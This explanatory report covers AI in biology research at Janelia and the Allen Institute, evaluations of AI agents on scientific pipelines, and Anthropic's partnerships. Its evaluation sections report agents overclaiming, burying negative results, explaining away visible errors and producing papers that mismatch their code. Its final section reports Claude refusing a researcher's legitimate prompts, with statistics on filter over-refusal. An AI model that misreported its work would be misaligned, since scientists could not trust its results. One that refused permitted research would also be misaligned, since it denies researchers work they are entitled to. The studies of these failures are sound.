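Anthropic joined an AI programme already well under way at Janelia. HHMI had announced the programme, AI@HHMI, in August 2024, a year and a half before the February agreement. Its ten-year budget of $500 million averages $50 million a year, a large sum for a campus whose annual operating budget, according to an undated Janelia flyer, is $130 million.

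Scientists in HHMI laboratories across the country can propose projects. HHMI pays the full cost of those it accepts, and the scientists carry them out at Janelia with a new team of AI researchers, data scientists and engineers. Leaders of HHMI and Janelia review the projects regularly and move resources to new ones as old ones finish.

The projects vary widely. Rhiju Das at Stanford is using AI, very large biochemical datasets and online volunteers to predict the shapes of RNA molecules. Gerald Rubin, Janelia's founding director and now its head of biology, leads a project that uses light microscopes and AI to map the wiring of physically enlarged fly and fish brains. Misha Ahrens, in whose laboratory Ruetten connected her seven programs, leads a team building models of larval zebrafish. HHMI does not mention Claude in its descriptions of these projects, and most of the projects seem to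 need specialised models more than a general-purpose agent.

### AI in the loop

HHMI calls its approach "AI-in-the-Loop". A model proposes experiments, the laboratory runs them, and the results change what the model proposes next. In most biology so far, scientists have collected a dataset and then trained a model on it, so the model couldn't influence which data they collected.

A laboratory that can afford to test 1,000 versions of a protein could test them all at once, or it could test 250, train a model on the results, use it to choose the next 250, and repeat this twice more. The second plan costs about the same and is usually better, because the later tests concentrate on the kinds of change that worked earlier. But it takes four rounds instead of one, so it only makes sense if each round is fairly quick.

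HHMI's plans include so much automation because slow manual work would limit the benefit of a model that chooses experiments quickly. Preparing fruit flies by hand holds up large screens, so Michael Reiser at Janelia and Mark Schnitzer at Stanford are developing robots that can pick up individual flies and experiment on them.

### A sensor for a new molecule

Alison Tebo and Srinivas Turaga lead the project that shows the loop most clearly. They want to design biosensors for metabolites, the molecules that the body builds and breaks down, such as glucose. *Genetically encoded tools for tracking metabolites in live cells* describes how scientists usually build these sensors, by attaching one or more fluorescent proteins to a protein that binds the metabolite. When the metabolite binds, the binding protein changes shape. Short stretches of protein called linkers pass this change on to the fluorescent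 part, which becomes brighter or dimmer, so a microscope can detect the metabolite in a living cell.

Nobody can reliably predict which linkers will work. There are 20 standard amino acids, so a sensor with four linker positions has 20⁴, or 160,000, possible combinations. Scientists typically test up to a few thousand variants, and 5,000 would be about 3% of the total. They can also change the rest of the protein. If that part has 400 amino acids, there are 7,600 ways to change one of them and about 29 million ways to change two.

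Surprisingly little of what people learn from one sensor helps with the next. "We sort of have to re-hack the system every single time," Tebo told HHMI. Her team plans to train its models on new measurements and 20 years of Janelia's data about earlier sensors, and to build on existing protein models such as AlphaFold.

According to HHMI's job advertisement *AI Engineer Metabolic Sensor Design*, the new measurements come from optical pooled screening. In this method, scientists put thousands of variants into a single population of cells, normally one variant per cell. A microscope records how brightly each cell glows. For a biosensor, the useful comparison is between its brightness before and after the metabolite arrives. Sequencing then identifies the variant in each cell, so the team gets a table that pairs each protein sequence with its brightness and response.

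The model learns from this table how changes in the sequence affect the sensor. One change might make the sensor much brighter but weaken its response, while another strengthens the response but dims it slightly. A scientist looking for the best single change might reject both, but the model could propose combining them. The next screen would test the combination. If it didn't work, the model would learn that the two changes interfere with each other, and its next proposals should improve.

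Tebo's aim of developing a sensor in months instead of years depends on needing fewer rounds. If each round takes two months and a good sensor needs twelve rounds, the work takes two years. With four rounds, it would take eight months. Cells would still take as long to grow, but the model could rule out many unpromising variants, and the old data might make the first few rounds unnecessary.

Screening on this scale is realistic. *Advances and perspectives in genetically encoded biosensors for biomarker detection* describes another group that built and measured thousands of biosensors in parallel, including a library of 5,184 combinations for malonyl-CoA, a molecule that cells use to make fats. Whether lessons from old sensors will carry over to new molecules is less certain. Tebo says they transfer poorly "at least for humans". A model may do better because it can compare far more variants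 than a person can, but if glucose and calcium sensors have little in common, there will be little to transfer. The team could test this by leaving one type of sensor out of the training data and checking whether the model's first proposals for it beat an expert's.

When HHMI described the project in January 2026, it reported no finished sensor and no measured time savings, so developing a sensor in months instead of years was still a goal. Turaga hopes any scientist will eventually be able to enter a molecule and receive a candidate sensor to try.

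No source connects the project to Anthropic. The project's models are narrow tools like AlphaFold. An agent could support them, for example by preparing the data or checking a failed screen, but the job advertisement lists experience with protein models and does not mention language models.

### The fish

In mid-June 2026 Janelia announced a much larger commitment to the same approach. HHMI describes a ten-year effort that aims equally to understand how the brain generates complex behaviour and to develop a way for biologists and AI to make discoveries together. The first goal depends on the tiny fish *Danionella*. The second involves an AI-in-the-loop tool for generating hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting data.

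*Danionella* has see-through skin and lacks the top part of its skull, so researchers can see into its brain with a microscope. It stays transparent as an adult, when it has about 650,000 neurons, whereas zebrafish are transparent only as larvae, when they have about 80,000 neurons and a limited social life. Adult *Danionella* swim in schools and court each other, and the males defend their territory with loud clicks. Hamilton (2026) reports in *Why a brain research lab is switching from fruit flies to tiny fish* that scientists identified the species they now favour only in 2021.

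Janelia plans to triple its space for fish to 6,000 square feet and expects the number of scientists working on *Danionella* to rise from about 10 to 100 or more, according to Michigan Public's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026). Janelia also wants to map every connection in the fish's brain, as its scientists helped do for the fruit fly.

HHMI's president, Erin O'Shea, said she would be "ecstatic" to understand one complex behaviour, such as schooling, within ten years. Scientists often have to hold a fish still to record from its brain, which makes it hard to study how it swims with others. Matthew Lovett-Barron, of the University of California, San Diego, puts his fish in a virtual reality with simulated companions. Janelia eventually wants to record individual cells in fish that swim freely, so its engineers will have to build a microscope that can do this.

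### More data than people can look at

Rubin argues that scientists need to see all the neurons firing at once to understand how the brain works as a whole, but he told Hamilton that a human "can't look at" the resulting data. A microscope that measured 650,000 neurons five times a second for an hour would produce 11.7 billion measurements. A person who spent ten seconds on each neuron's activity would need about 226 eight-hour days to review that hour of data from one fish.

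An adult *Danionella* has about eight times as many neurons as a larval zebrafish but 66 times as many pairs of neurons, roughly 211 billion. Ordinary software can search these pairs for neurons that tend to fire together, but even if only one unrelated pair in a million passed the threshold by chance, the results would include more than 200,000 meaningless pairs.

Faster analysis would solve only part of the problem, because somebody also has to decide which patterns deserve an experiment. Janelia's tool could help most with that decision. In a study of schooling, it might detect a group of neurons that becomes active just before a fish turns towards its neighbour. It could check the wiring map to see whether the group connects to neurons that control swimming, then propose switching off the group to see whether the fish still turns. If the fish did, the tool would have to look for another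 explanation.

This loop is harder to build than the one for biosensors. A sensor's change in brightness shows immediately whether one variant is better than another, but two explanations of schooling can fit the same recording equally well. Scientists would need to test the predictions of the tool's hypotheses in new fish, preferably after altering the fish's brains. Each test could take weeks, so the tool would have far fewer results to learn from.

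Janelia will develop the technology on fruit flies and larval zebrafish first. This seems sensible, because its scientists already know both animals well and have recorded large numbers of neurons at once in the larvae. Nelson Spruston, Janelia's executive director, told The Transmitter that the aim is to see whether AI can "sharpen the thinking of human scientists".

### Whether Anthropic has a part in it

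The tool would do some of the same work as the agents in the February agreement. Jonah Cool of Anthropic had already told Goldman that models were moving towards helping form hypotheses, and Janelia and Anthropic also began the Model Hardware Standard together. It would therefore be unsurprising if Claude became part of the tool.

But neither The Transmitter nor NPR, the US public radio network for which Hamilton reported, mentions Anthropic in covering the June plan, and HHMI's short summary doesn't name a supplier. Janelia could use Claude, another company's model, its own models or a mixture. The tool is not known to be a product of the partnership. There is also no evidence that the partnership led to the reorganisation, which Rubin explained in terms of Janelia's scientific mission.

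### The closures

To make room for the *Danionella* work, Janelia is closing two research programmes, Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience (begun in 2019) and 4D Cellular Physiology (begun in 2022). Janelia had said it would fund each for 15 years, which would have taken them to about 2034 and 2037.

Janelia is also phasing out research on rodents. Six to eight rodent laboratories must close, but it offered others the chance to change their focus to fit the new projects. The heads of the rodent laboratories have about three years to finish their work and find new positions, and Janelia plans to give each an extra $1 million for the move. HHMI's funding for scientists at other institutions will not change.

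The Transmitter did not name the laboratories that must close, but the decision could affect some of Janelia's AI research. Janelia includes the Tervo Lab, which develops tools for studying social interaction in rodents, among its AI groups.

Rubin called the change a "major course correction". He said the two programmes have first-rate scientists but don't meet Janelia's main criterion, which is that the research wouldn't happen anywhere else. Many universities study mice, but few could afford thousands of fish tanks, new microscopes and a large team of engineers for a project that may produce nothing for years. Rubin acknowledges that the project may fail.

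Several outside scientists agreed with the choice of animal. Philippe Mourrain of Stanford said it makes sense because neuroscience relies too heavily on the mouse. Lovett-Barron was surprised but excited. Both already work with *Danionella* and will benefit from Janelia's tools. Kenneth Miller, a neuroscientist at Columbia, had not known of the fish before, so his support may count for more. He called the decision bold and thought Janelia had probably picked the right system for studying how a nervous system produces behaviour.

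Nick Steinmetz, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, objected to spending so much on what he called a "niche topic of uncertain value in neuroscience" when research money is scarce. The fish's value is indeed uncertain, because biologists know much less about *Danionella* than about mice or zebrafish, and a complete recording of its brain might still not explain how it behaves. Rubin would presumably reply that safer projects belong at universities.

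The scientists who have to leave object mainly to how Janelia treated them. Its group leaders cannot earn tenure or apply for outside grants, but in return they get steady funding and freedom from pressure to publish often. One group leader in the cognitive neuroscience programme told The Transmitter that "all promises of long-term stability have been broken". Four or five years had been long enough to set up difficult experiments but not to publish the results, and the group leader now has to compete for jobs against people with more publications and early-career grants. A scientist in the other programme no longer trusts HHMI. Both spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

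Janelia never guaranteed anyone a permanent place. *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*, an earlier article by Rubin and O'Shea, explains that group leaders who pass a review after five years receive another five. Those who fail the ten-year review get two years of transitional funding. The three years now offered are more generous than those two, but someone who leaves after a ten-year review has had a decade to publish. A group leader who arrived in 2022 could have expected to stay until 2032 after passing the first review, and may now have to leave in 2029.

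Spruston acknowledged that the decision creates difficulties for the people leaving and said Janelia is doing everything it can to help them. The damage to trust could also affect the fish project, which needs scientists willing to spend many years on experiments that may not work. Recruits now know that Janelia ended two 15-year programmes early. Spruston says it is too soon to tell whether the fly and zebrafish research will continue once the *Danionella* work is running.

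## How well agents turn data into validated findings in independent tests

Kristin Branson's laboratory at Janelia develops software that tracks fruit flies in video. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, tested whether AI agents could write such software themselves. The team, from Cornell University and Janelia, is independent of Anthropic but not of HHMI, which helped pay for the work. Their results for Claude are mixed, and they report the failures in detail.

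An agent's finding is plausible if it fits the data it came from and a knowledgeable reader sees nothing wrong with it. It is validated only when it passes a check against new evidence. Agents produce plausible findings quickly and cheaply. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite a system that writes a complete research paper for about $15, and conclude that AI produces plausible results faster than it can show they are correct.

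Most tests of agents measure whether an agent's analysis agrees with an expert's. An agent that fails has little chance of producing a valid finding, but passing does not guarantee one, because the effect it reports may not replicate in new experiments.

### A fly experiment in seven stages

The experiment uses optogenetics, in which scientists genetically modify chosen neurons so that light controls them. The scientists shine the light on walking flies and film them to see whether it changes how long each foot stays on the ground. They compare ten genetic lines of flies with a control group.

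The software gets from the video to the answer in seven stages. Horstmann and colleagues tested Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4. Each agent tried each stage separately three times, with correct inputs, and then tried the whole pipeline. For most stages, the agent had three videos to work with when writing its program, and the researchers ran that program on all 44 videos.

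The researchers compared the results with those of the scientists' own software. Where people had labelled the right answers, the agent's program had to be about as accurate as the scientists'. Elsewhere, its output had to match theirs within a set tolerance. To fully pass most stages, the program had to do this on at least 95% of the videos. Doubling the tolerances left 92% of the verdicts unchanged, so the results don't depend much on the exact tolerances chosen.

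| Stage | What the program must do | Passes alone (of 6) | Passes in the full pipeline (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | Follow each fly through the video | 0 | 0 |
| Registration | Convert positions from pixels to millimetres | 5 | 1 |
| Keypoint tracking | Find 21 points on each fly's body | 6 | 1 |
| Behaviour features | Calculate speeds and other quantities from given equations | 6 | 1 |
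| Walking classifier | Decide when a fly is walking | 5 | 3 |
| Gait segmentation | Decide when each foot is on the ground | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical comparison | Test each genetic line for an effect | 4 | 0 |

(In the full pipeline, the researchers had to supply correct body tracking before they could score behaviour features and gait segmentation.)

The results for single stages are encouraging. An expert can take days to months to build a keypoint tracker or a walking classifier, and the agents nearly always succeeded at both. Claude Code's errors in keypoint tracking were only about 9% larger than those of the scientists' software, and several submissions for these two stages equalled or beat that software. The programs average 447 lines of code, compared with 41 in the most similar earlier benchmark.

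The agents' failures also led researchers to mistakes made by people. When agents kept failing registration on certain videos, the researchers found that the reference answers had flipped coordinates. They also found that the scientists' definitions of some behaviour features contained errors that several rounds of peer review had missed.

Horstmann and colleagues also ran both models in another agent framework, Terminus-2. Opus 4.6 passed gait segmentation in two of three trials with that framework, but no agent in any framework passed body tracking.

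### Why the full pipeline failed

The agents failed all 12 attempts at the full pipeline. In six trials they received the raw data and the scientific goal, and in the other six they also received detailed instructions for every stage. Across all the trials, they found one of 48 significant effects.

A long pipeline can be expected to fail some of the time. If each stage succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, then all *n* stages succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 90% per stage, a six-stage pipeline would succeed about 53% of the time and this seven-stage one about 48%. For this pipeline to succeed 90% of the time, each stage would have to succeed about 98.5% of the time.

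The agents never succeeded at body tracking, so the full analysis was bound to fail. The researchers therefore replaced the agents' tracking with correct data, but the final comparison still failed in all six trials. When they supplied correct results from every earlier stage, it passed in three of the six, so earlier errors clearly caused many of the failures.

But the agents also did worse at individual stages when they had to do them together. The researchers scored registration, keypoint tracking and the walking classifier so that mistakes in earlier stages could not lower the scores. Claude Code and Codex passed 16 of 18 trials of these stages when they did each one alone (89%), but only 5 of 18 as part of the pipeline (28%). At 89% each, all three stages would succeed together about 70% of the time, compared with about 2% at 28% each. The simple formula is therefore too optimistic if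 it uses success rates from stages tested alone.

The agents seem to have done each stage less carefully when they had seven to complete. Claude Code trained its keypoint trackers for less time. Codex left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which it had used every time it did the stage alone. Nearly half of the keypoint and walking models were in the wrong format, although the instructions specified the right one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the agents have trouble managing long tasks and finding the relevant instruction in a long text.

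Some of these problems look easy to fix. An ordinary program can reject a file in the wrong format and request another. A multi-agent system like the one the Allen Institute plans could give each stage to a separate agent, which would see only the instructions for that stage. This might bring success rates back towards those in the single-stage column, but the researchers didn't test it, and body tracking would still fail.

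### Why the agents' own plots helped so little

In body tracking, the agents had no score to improve, unlike in the stages they did well. For keypoint tracking, for example, they had labelled images and a target error, so they could change the program, measure the error and keep the better version. They submitted their best version in 9 of the 11 trials in which they made more than one.

For body tracking, the agents had only the videos. A scientist would draw the program's output on top of the video and check whether the marks follow the flies. The agents often looked at images, but this rarely helped. In six of eight trials, the agent submitted a version worse than one it had already made, and in four it submitted one worse than its first attempt.

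The researchers classified each time an agent looked at an image by what happened next. Sometimes the agent had made an image that couldn't be used to answer its question. Other times the image showed a real problem, but the agent misread the image or noticed the problem and explained it away. In every task where agents looked at images, these failures outnumbered the times when looking led to a correct fix.

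In one trial, Codex tried to rotate the images so the fly always faced the same way before training its keypoint tracker, but its rotation code had a bug. It looked at an image, noticed the poor alignment and attributed it to the fly's wings. It then applied a filter to remove their influence and checked the image again. The fly was still misaligned, but Codex judged the alignment acceptable and began training.

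A plot therefore helps only if the agent chooses the right one, reads it correctly and treats a bad result as a reason to change the code. This is a serious weakness for Janelia, where much of the data is images. Scientists could partly avoid it by labelling a few hundred frames by hand. Body tracking could then be scored against those labels, and agents already solve problems with a score well.

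### Newer models and data from the mouse brain

Branson also helped test newer models on a different task. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave agents the data, code and text of eight published studies of the mouse brain, including one from the Allen Institute. The agents had to convert each dataset into a common format, which another program used to predict what the animal was doing from its neural activity. Converting the data is dull and takes scientists a lot of time, so it is a good candidate for automation.

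Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed all 48 runs, and the converted data always worked in the prediction program. But the results matched the scientists' reference on every measure in only 11 runs, and in none of the six that used the Allen Institute's data. A human expert then rated 1,236 of the agents' individual decisions and judged 159 (13%) wrong or worrying.

In one of the mistakes, Claude Code divided the Allen Institute's data into time intervals so long that they hid much of the change in the neurons' activity. This made the prediction task easier, so the predictions were more accurate than the reference even though the converted dataset was worse.

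Newer models did better by a statistically significant margin, and there is no obvious reason for the improvement to stop. Claude Opus 5 with improved instructions had the highest average score of any combination tested, at 91%, but neither it nor GPT-5.6 eliminated errors from complete runs. Zhang and Branson had rewritten the instructions after seeing how agents failed on these same eight datasets, so the score might be lower on other datasets.

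Zhang and Branson also asked agents to find the mistakes. Without a reference solution, Claude caught 28% of the 159 mistakes and Codex caught 56%. A second human expert caught 60% and raised 59 false alarms, compared with Codex's 234. With the reference solution, Claude caught 72% and Codex 86%, again with many false alarms. Having one company's model judge the other's work brought no clear benefit, so using a critic from another company may not solve the problem of shared mistakes.

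Real research usually has no reference solution, because nobody has done the work yet. Scientists could prepare one for a small part of a dataset and use it to estimate the agent's error rate on the rest.

### What "ignored evidence in 68%" means

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran scientific agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, they report that the agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces (records of everything an agent did and wrote during one run).

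The 68% comes from a sample of 626 traces, according to the paper's appendix, not from all 25,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on, then linked them. Human experts who checked 25 of the traces agreed with about 96% of its labels and links. A trace counted towards the 68% if it contained evidence that the agent collected but never used.

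This is a much weaker claim than saying that agents ignore 68% of their evidence. If an agent collects 20 pieces of evidence and has a 5.5% chance of overlooking each one, it will overlook at least one in about 68% of runs. The labelling rules also counted every reply from a tool as evidence, even a list of files, and a good scientist ignores many such replies.

Another reason for caution is that the rate of unused evidence is evidently a poor guide to whether an agent will get the right answer. According to the appendix's table, the rate was 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. (The appendix's text gives 88% for the first two.) Yet Claude performed best of the three on the tasks. It called more tools, so it had more evidence to leave unused. Unused evidence was also more common in routine computational tasks (82%), where the agents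 did well, than in tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses (60%).

Some individual failures are still bad. In one run, Claude had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It asked for every structure with the right chemical formula and received 20 candidates, including the correct one, but then guessed structures one at a time without using the list to narrow them down.

Other results are harder to explain away. Agents changed a hypothesis because evidence contradicted it in only 26% of traces, and in 53% they stated a hypothesis they never tested. In the two hardest chemistry areas, an agent had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts at the same task. However, the best agents scored close to perfect on guided computational tasks, such as simulating molecules. This fits the fly study, where agents were good at work with a clear procedure and much worse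 when they had to judge for themselves whether they were right.

All three models were old by the end of 2026, and newer ones would surely score higher, but forming hypotheses still seems difficult for agents. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested whether agents could propose the mechanism behind a set of observations. The best agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 23 points below the reference answers on easy tasks and 32 points below on hard ones. Giving agents scientific skills made some of them faster but did not consistently improve their hypotheses.

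### Reports that look better than the research

Agents sometimes obtain a correct negative result and then write a report that hides it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined agents on 100 research tasks and found that they overclaimed and buried negative results in 78.1% of analyses. In 69.0%, they relied on shortcuts or on a test that could not have failed. The agents often recognised a problem and mentioned it in one section while claiming success in the headline.

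*Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports similar problems in papers written by AI research agents. An automated judge compared the papers with the agents' code and results. The papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the described method matched the code and 38% of the checks on whether numbers could be traced to their source.

Neither study is specifically about biology, but both strengthen the case for provenance. Ordinary software could automate part of the comparison between a report and its code.

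### What rules and required checks can fix

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a system that gives agents explicit rules meant to prevent such failures. It is for brain imaging, where scientists must make many debatable choices. When 70 teams analysed the same brain scans in an earlier study, no two used the same sequence of steps, and their conclusions differed substantially.

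Brain Researcher gives a model a catalogue of analysis tools, a knowledge graph with about 746,000 entries, and rules for when each tool is suitable. Before an analysis, the scientist records the question, the permitted methods and the checks a result must pass. Afterwards, the system labels each claim, for example as accepted, qualified or rejected. The Allen Institute's plan also includes a knowledge graph, so the results give an early indication of how much one might help.

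Brain Researcher's developers tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 60 tasks. The models' first action used a correct tool or type of analysis 23.3% of the time without Brain Researcher and 93.6% of the time with it, and all seven models improved. The developers ran the test themselves, and one of the paper's authors helped choose the correct answers, which may share vocabulary with the catalogue. The real improvement could therefore be smaller, though even a much smaller one would be important.

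The system helped much less when the models had to support their claims. On 50 other questions, the developers counted a claim as grounded only if AI judges could find the evidence it cited and at least two of the three judges agreed that the evidence supported it. The share of grounded claims rose from 4.6% to 22.0%. The judges classed none of the failed citations they examined as invented. Most pointed to a real source on another subject (65%) or one that supported only part of the claim (28%), so a program that only checks whether a reference exists would accept them.

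The difference between the two results makes sense because an agent can choose the right tool for a type of brain scan using facts that someone can write down once, such as which format the tool accepts. To decide whether a paper supports a particular claim, the agent has to read what the paper found and how, and judge each case separately.

Ríos-García and colleagues appear to disagree about how much such systems can help, because in their study the software around the model explained only 1.5% of the variation in success that their analysis accounted for. But they compared two general ways of letting a model call tools, and neither added expert knowledge of the field, so their result is only weak evidence about systems that do. An institute with decades of knowledge about brain cells could plausibly improve its agents a great deal by writing that knowledge down.

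Rules also miss errors that nobody thought to write a rule for. In one study, Brain Researcher examined whether people with schizophrenia differ from healthy people more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. After a technical fault, a general-purpose agent took over part of the analysis. It counted any statistically significant difference as support for the hypothesis, even one in the opposite direction. Support therefore appeared almost universal, and the automated review approved the result. A person found the mistake by reading the code and looking at the results.

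After the correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. All the comparisons that used either of two common measures of connectivity supported it, and none that used either of two other measures did. A scientist who had tried only one measure could have done the analysis correctly and confidently published either conclusion, depending on the measure. The developers then added a rule that the direction of an effect must match the hypothesis, so the system should catch the original mistake if it recurs.

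### How much faster the whole project becomes

If an agent overcame all these problems and reduced months of analysis to hours, the effect on the whole project would depend on how much of its time went to analysis. If analysis takes up a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the project becomes 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) times faster. In a 24-month project with three months of analysis, *f* is 0.125. Even if analysis took no time, the project would take 21 months, which is only about 1.14 times faster.

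| Analysis in a 24-month project | Speed-up if analysis takes no time | Speed-up if a month of checking remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.14 times | 1.09 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 1.85 times |
| 21 months | 8 times | 6 times |

The last row might describe a team that reanalyses an existing brain atlas and does hardly any new experiments. The Allen Institute makes its data freely available, so outside scientists who reanalyse it could gain the most.

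An unreliable agent could still save a lot of time if its work is quick to check. Suppose it finishes an analysis in a day and gets it right 48% of the time, as in the seven-stage calculation, and a scientist needs five days to check each attempt. It will need about two attempts on average, so the scientist will have a correct analysis in about two and a half working weeks instead of three months. But this works only if the check reliably catches bad results and another attempt has a real chance of success, unlike with body tracking, where repeating the step would have produced more bad tracking.

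The formula also assumes that faster analysis wouldn't change how scientists run the project. If they could analyse each week's recordings overnight, they might notice a faulty microscope immediately, or drop a hopeless experiment after a month instead of a year. Those savings could easily exceed the three months of analysis, though none of these studies measured them.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week would let someone do about 1.18 times as much work, which is a large gain for a tool that many of the scientists adopted only recently. The seven-hour figure is the scientists' own estimate, and most of the researchers behind the survey work for Google, which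 sells AI models.

Nearly half of the scientists in the same survey reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Scientists also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output. Codreanu told Gamble that tasks AI may not yet do very well still hold back discovery. Physical experiments are the main example in biology.

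*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that fields will speed up at different rates. A computer can easily check a formal mathematical proof, so AI can try many ideas and keep the ones that work, but a biologist with a new idea about ageing may have to wait for mice to grow old to test it.

Scientists are nevertheless optimistic about AI. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, and 98% of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Their most common reason was that it would help complete research tasks faster. The study comes from OpenAI, and people who sign up for an AI tool are likely to think well of it.

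If a laboratory already has a backlog of hypotheses to test, more of the same quality would only add to it. An agent would help more by choosing which hypotheses to test, as Jonah Cool expects agents to do.

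## What Anthropic and the institutes gain, and where their interests may conflict

An agent that could pick the best ten experiments out of 100 would help the Allen Institute and HHMI do better science and give Anthropic a better product to sell. The two sides share many interests, but they have publicly described only part of what they are exchanging.

The institutes get more than software. Kim (2026) writes in *partnering with Anthropic to supercharge research and help cure disease* that Allen Institute scientists are joining forces with Anthropic's researchers and engineers. HHMI also gets more influence over the tools than an ordinary subscriber, who can report a fault but has no say in whether it is fixed. HHMI is to help develop AI models as well as use them, and Janelia helped start the Model Hardware Standard.

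Anthropic says it gains feedback from demanding users. It also wrote that the partnerships "position Claude at the center of scientific experimentation", which is a commercial as well as a scientific ambition.

Anthropic probably also gains reputation, though neither side mentions it. Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* reports that 79% of the scientists the company interviewed named trust and reliability as the main barrier to using AI. Biologists who are wary of AI companies may be less wary of one that works with an institute whose brain atlas they use every week.

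The partnerships may also impress investors. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) cites an August Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was trying to shore up investors' confidence before its share offering by talking about a bigger push into health care and biology. Anthropic's *Announcements* page gives 10 November as the start date for its presentations to investors. There is no evidence that the offering motivated the February agreements, though they surely help the company's case.

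### Later support for other scientists

The Allen Institute and HHMI, the founding partners, are now two of many institutions working with Anthropic. Anthropic's AI for Science scheme gives scientists free credits for using Claude, and Anthropic's *AI for Science program* describes a particular focus on biology. Four Australian research institutions joined in April 2026. A team at one of them, the Australian National University (ANU), uses Claude to analyse genetic data from people with rare diseases (ANU, 2026). *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research* (Nichols, 2026) describes a similar offer of credits to Canadian universities and AI institutes in July.

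In October, Anthropic highlighted 20 partners, including science funders, learned societies, institutions and research projects. By then the company had supported hundreds of projects in fields including biology, climate science and mathematics. It also committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up discovery with AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*.

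Most of this support differs from the February agreements, in which the institutes help develop the agents. Credits are also less flexible than money because they can't pay for laboratory tests. Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, an amount that in cash would buy 500 tests at Zihao Song's price of $100 per protein. Credits therefore help most in laboratories that need more analysis. They also bring scientists to Anthropic's product, and some will presumably pay for it later.

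### Changing supplier

A laboratory that builds its daily work around Claude could find it hard to switch if the price rose or a rival's model became better. Anthropic has tried to avoid this by making its hardware standard work with any company's language model. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Jonah Cool as saying, "We want to avoid vendor lock-in for scientists." This is a good design choice, but Anthropic will control the specification until it makes the standard open source, as it plans to do.

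Work done in Claude Science is partly portable. According to Anthropic, the application can run a laboratory's existing Python and R programs without changes, so scientists can store their analysis code elsewhere and keep using it if they leave. Another company's model could also read the instructions in a skill.

The adjustments that make those instructions work well are harder to move to another model. Suppose Jérôme Lecoq's team finds that its critic agents overlook sample sizes, and adds a strongly worded reminder. A different model might not need the reminder and might reject good citations because of it. The team would have to retest all of its roughly 20 skills, which would take about eight weeks at two working days each. The team would also need replacements for the built-in reviewer and for the records that link each figure to its code.

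A large institute can spare eight weeks, but a small laboratory might put up with a worse model to avoid the work. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* offers academic and nonprofit laboratories Claude "at no cost to start". The free places last a year, and by then a laboratory may have a lot of work that depends on Claude.

The founding partners are in a stronger position because they work with other suppliers. The Allen Institute is a customer for OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind. Poltorak's (2026) *Researchers say Anthropic’s release of Claude Science will help* calls Claude Science Anthropic's answer to that model. The institute will also contribute large datasets and biological models to the Virtual Biology Initiative, a project to gather open data for AI models of the cell. The chipmaker NVIDIA is a key technology partner, according to Biohub (2026). HHMI has worked with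 Google, and one of its investigators, the Nobel laureate David Baker, is the lead scientific director of AI BioDesign, according to the Allen Institute's *AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*.

Of these, OpenAI offers the most direct replacement for Claude, since NVIDIA mainly provides computing and software and AI BioDesign is developing specialised biological models. The institutes could find out how dependent they are on Claude by running a few of their agents' regular tasks on another company's model each year and recording how much they had to change.

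### Questions that Claude refuses

Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, told Mackenzie that Claude refused some of his team's prompts about herpesviruses and brain tumours. He understood why Anthropic wanted to be careful but found the restrictions too stifling. "We're not doing anything that's biosecurity-related in the slightest," he said.

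People have ordinary medical reasons to ask about herpesviruses and brain tumours together. Scientists have studied whether herpesviruses affect the risk of brain tumours, and have engineered the viruses to attack tumour cells. But knowing how a virus enters cells or evades the immune system could also help someone make a virus more dangerous, so biologists call such knowledge dual-use. A filter that checks only the prompt often can't determine the person's purpose.

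Most of the questions blocked by even a very accurate filter would be harmless, because so few people intend harm. Suppose that one in 100,000 biology questions comes from someone planning an attack, and that a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of ten million questions, it would block 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99.9% of its refusals would affect legitimate users. Anthropic could reasonably accept this, since one successful attack might kill a great many people. But the mistaken refusals would mostly affect virus researchers.

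An access programme reduces the problem by checking who the users are. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to its Opus models, because its more capable Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. It was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants. In pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect*, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said that Opus gives "really extensive access" to abilities in biology and chemistry.

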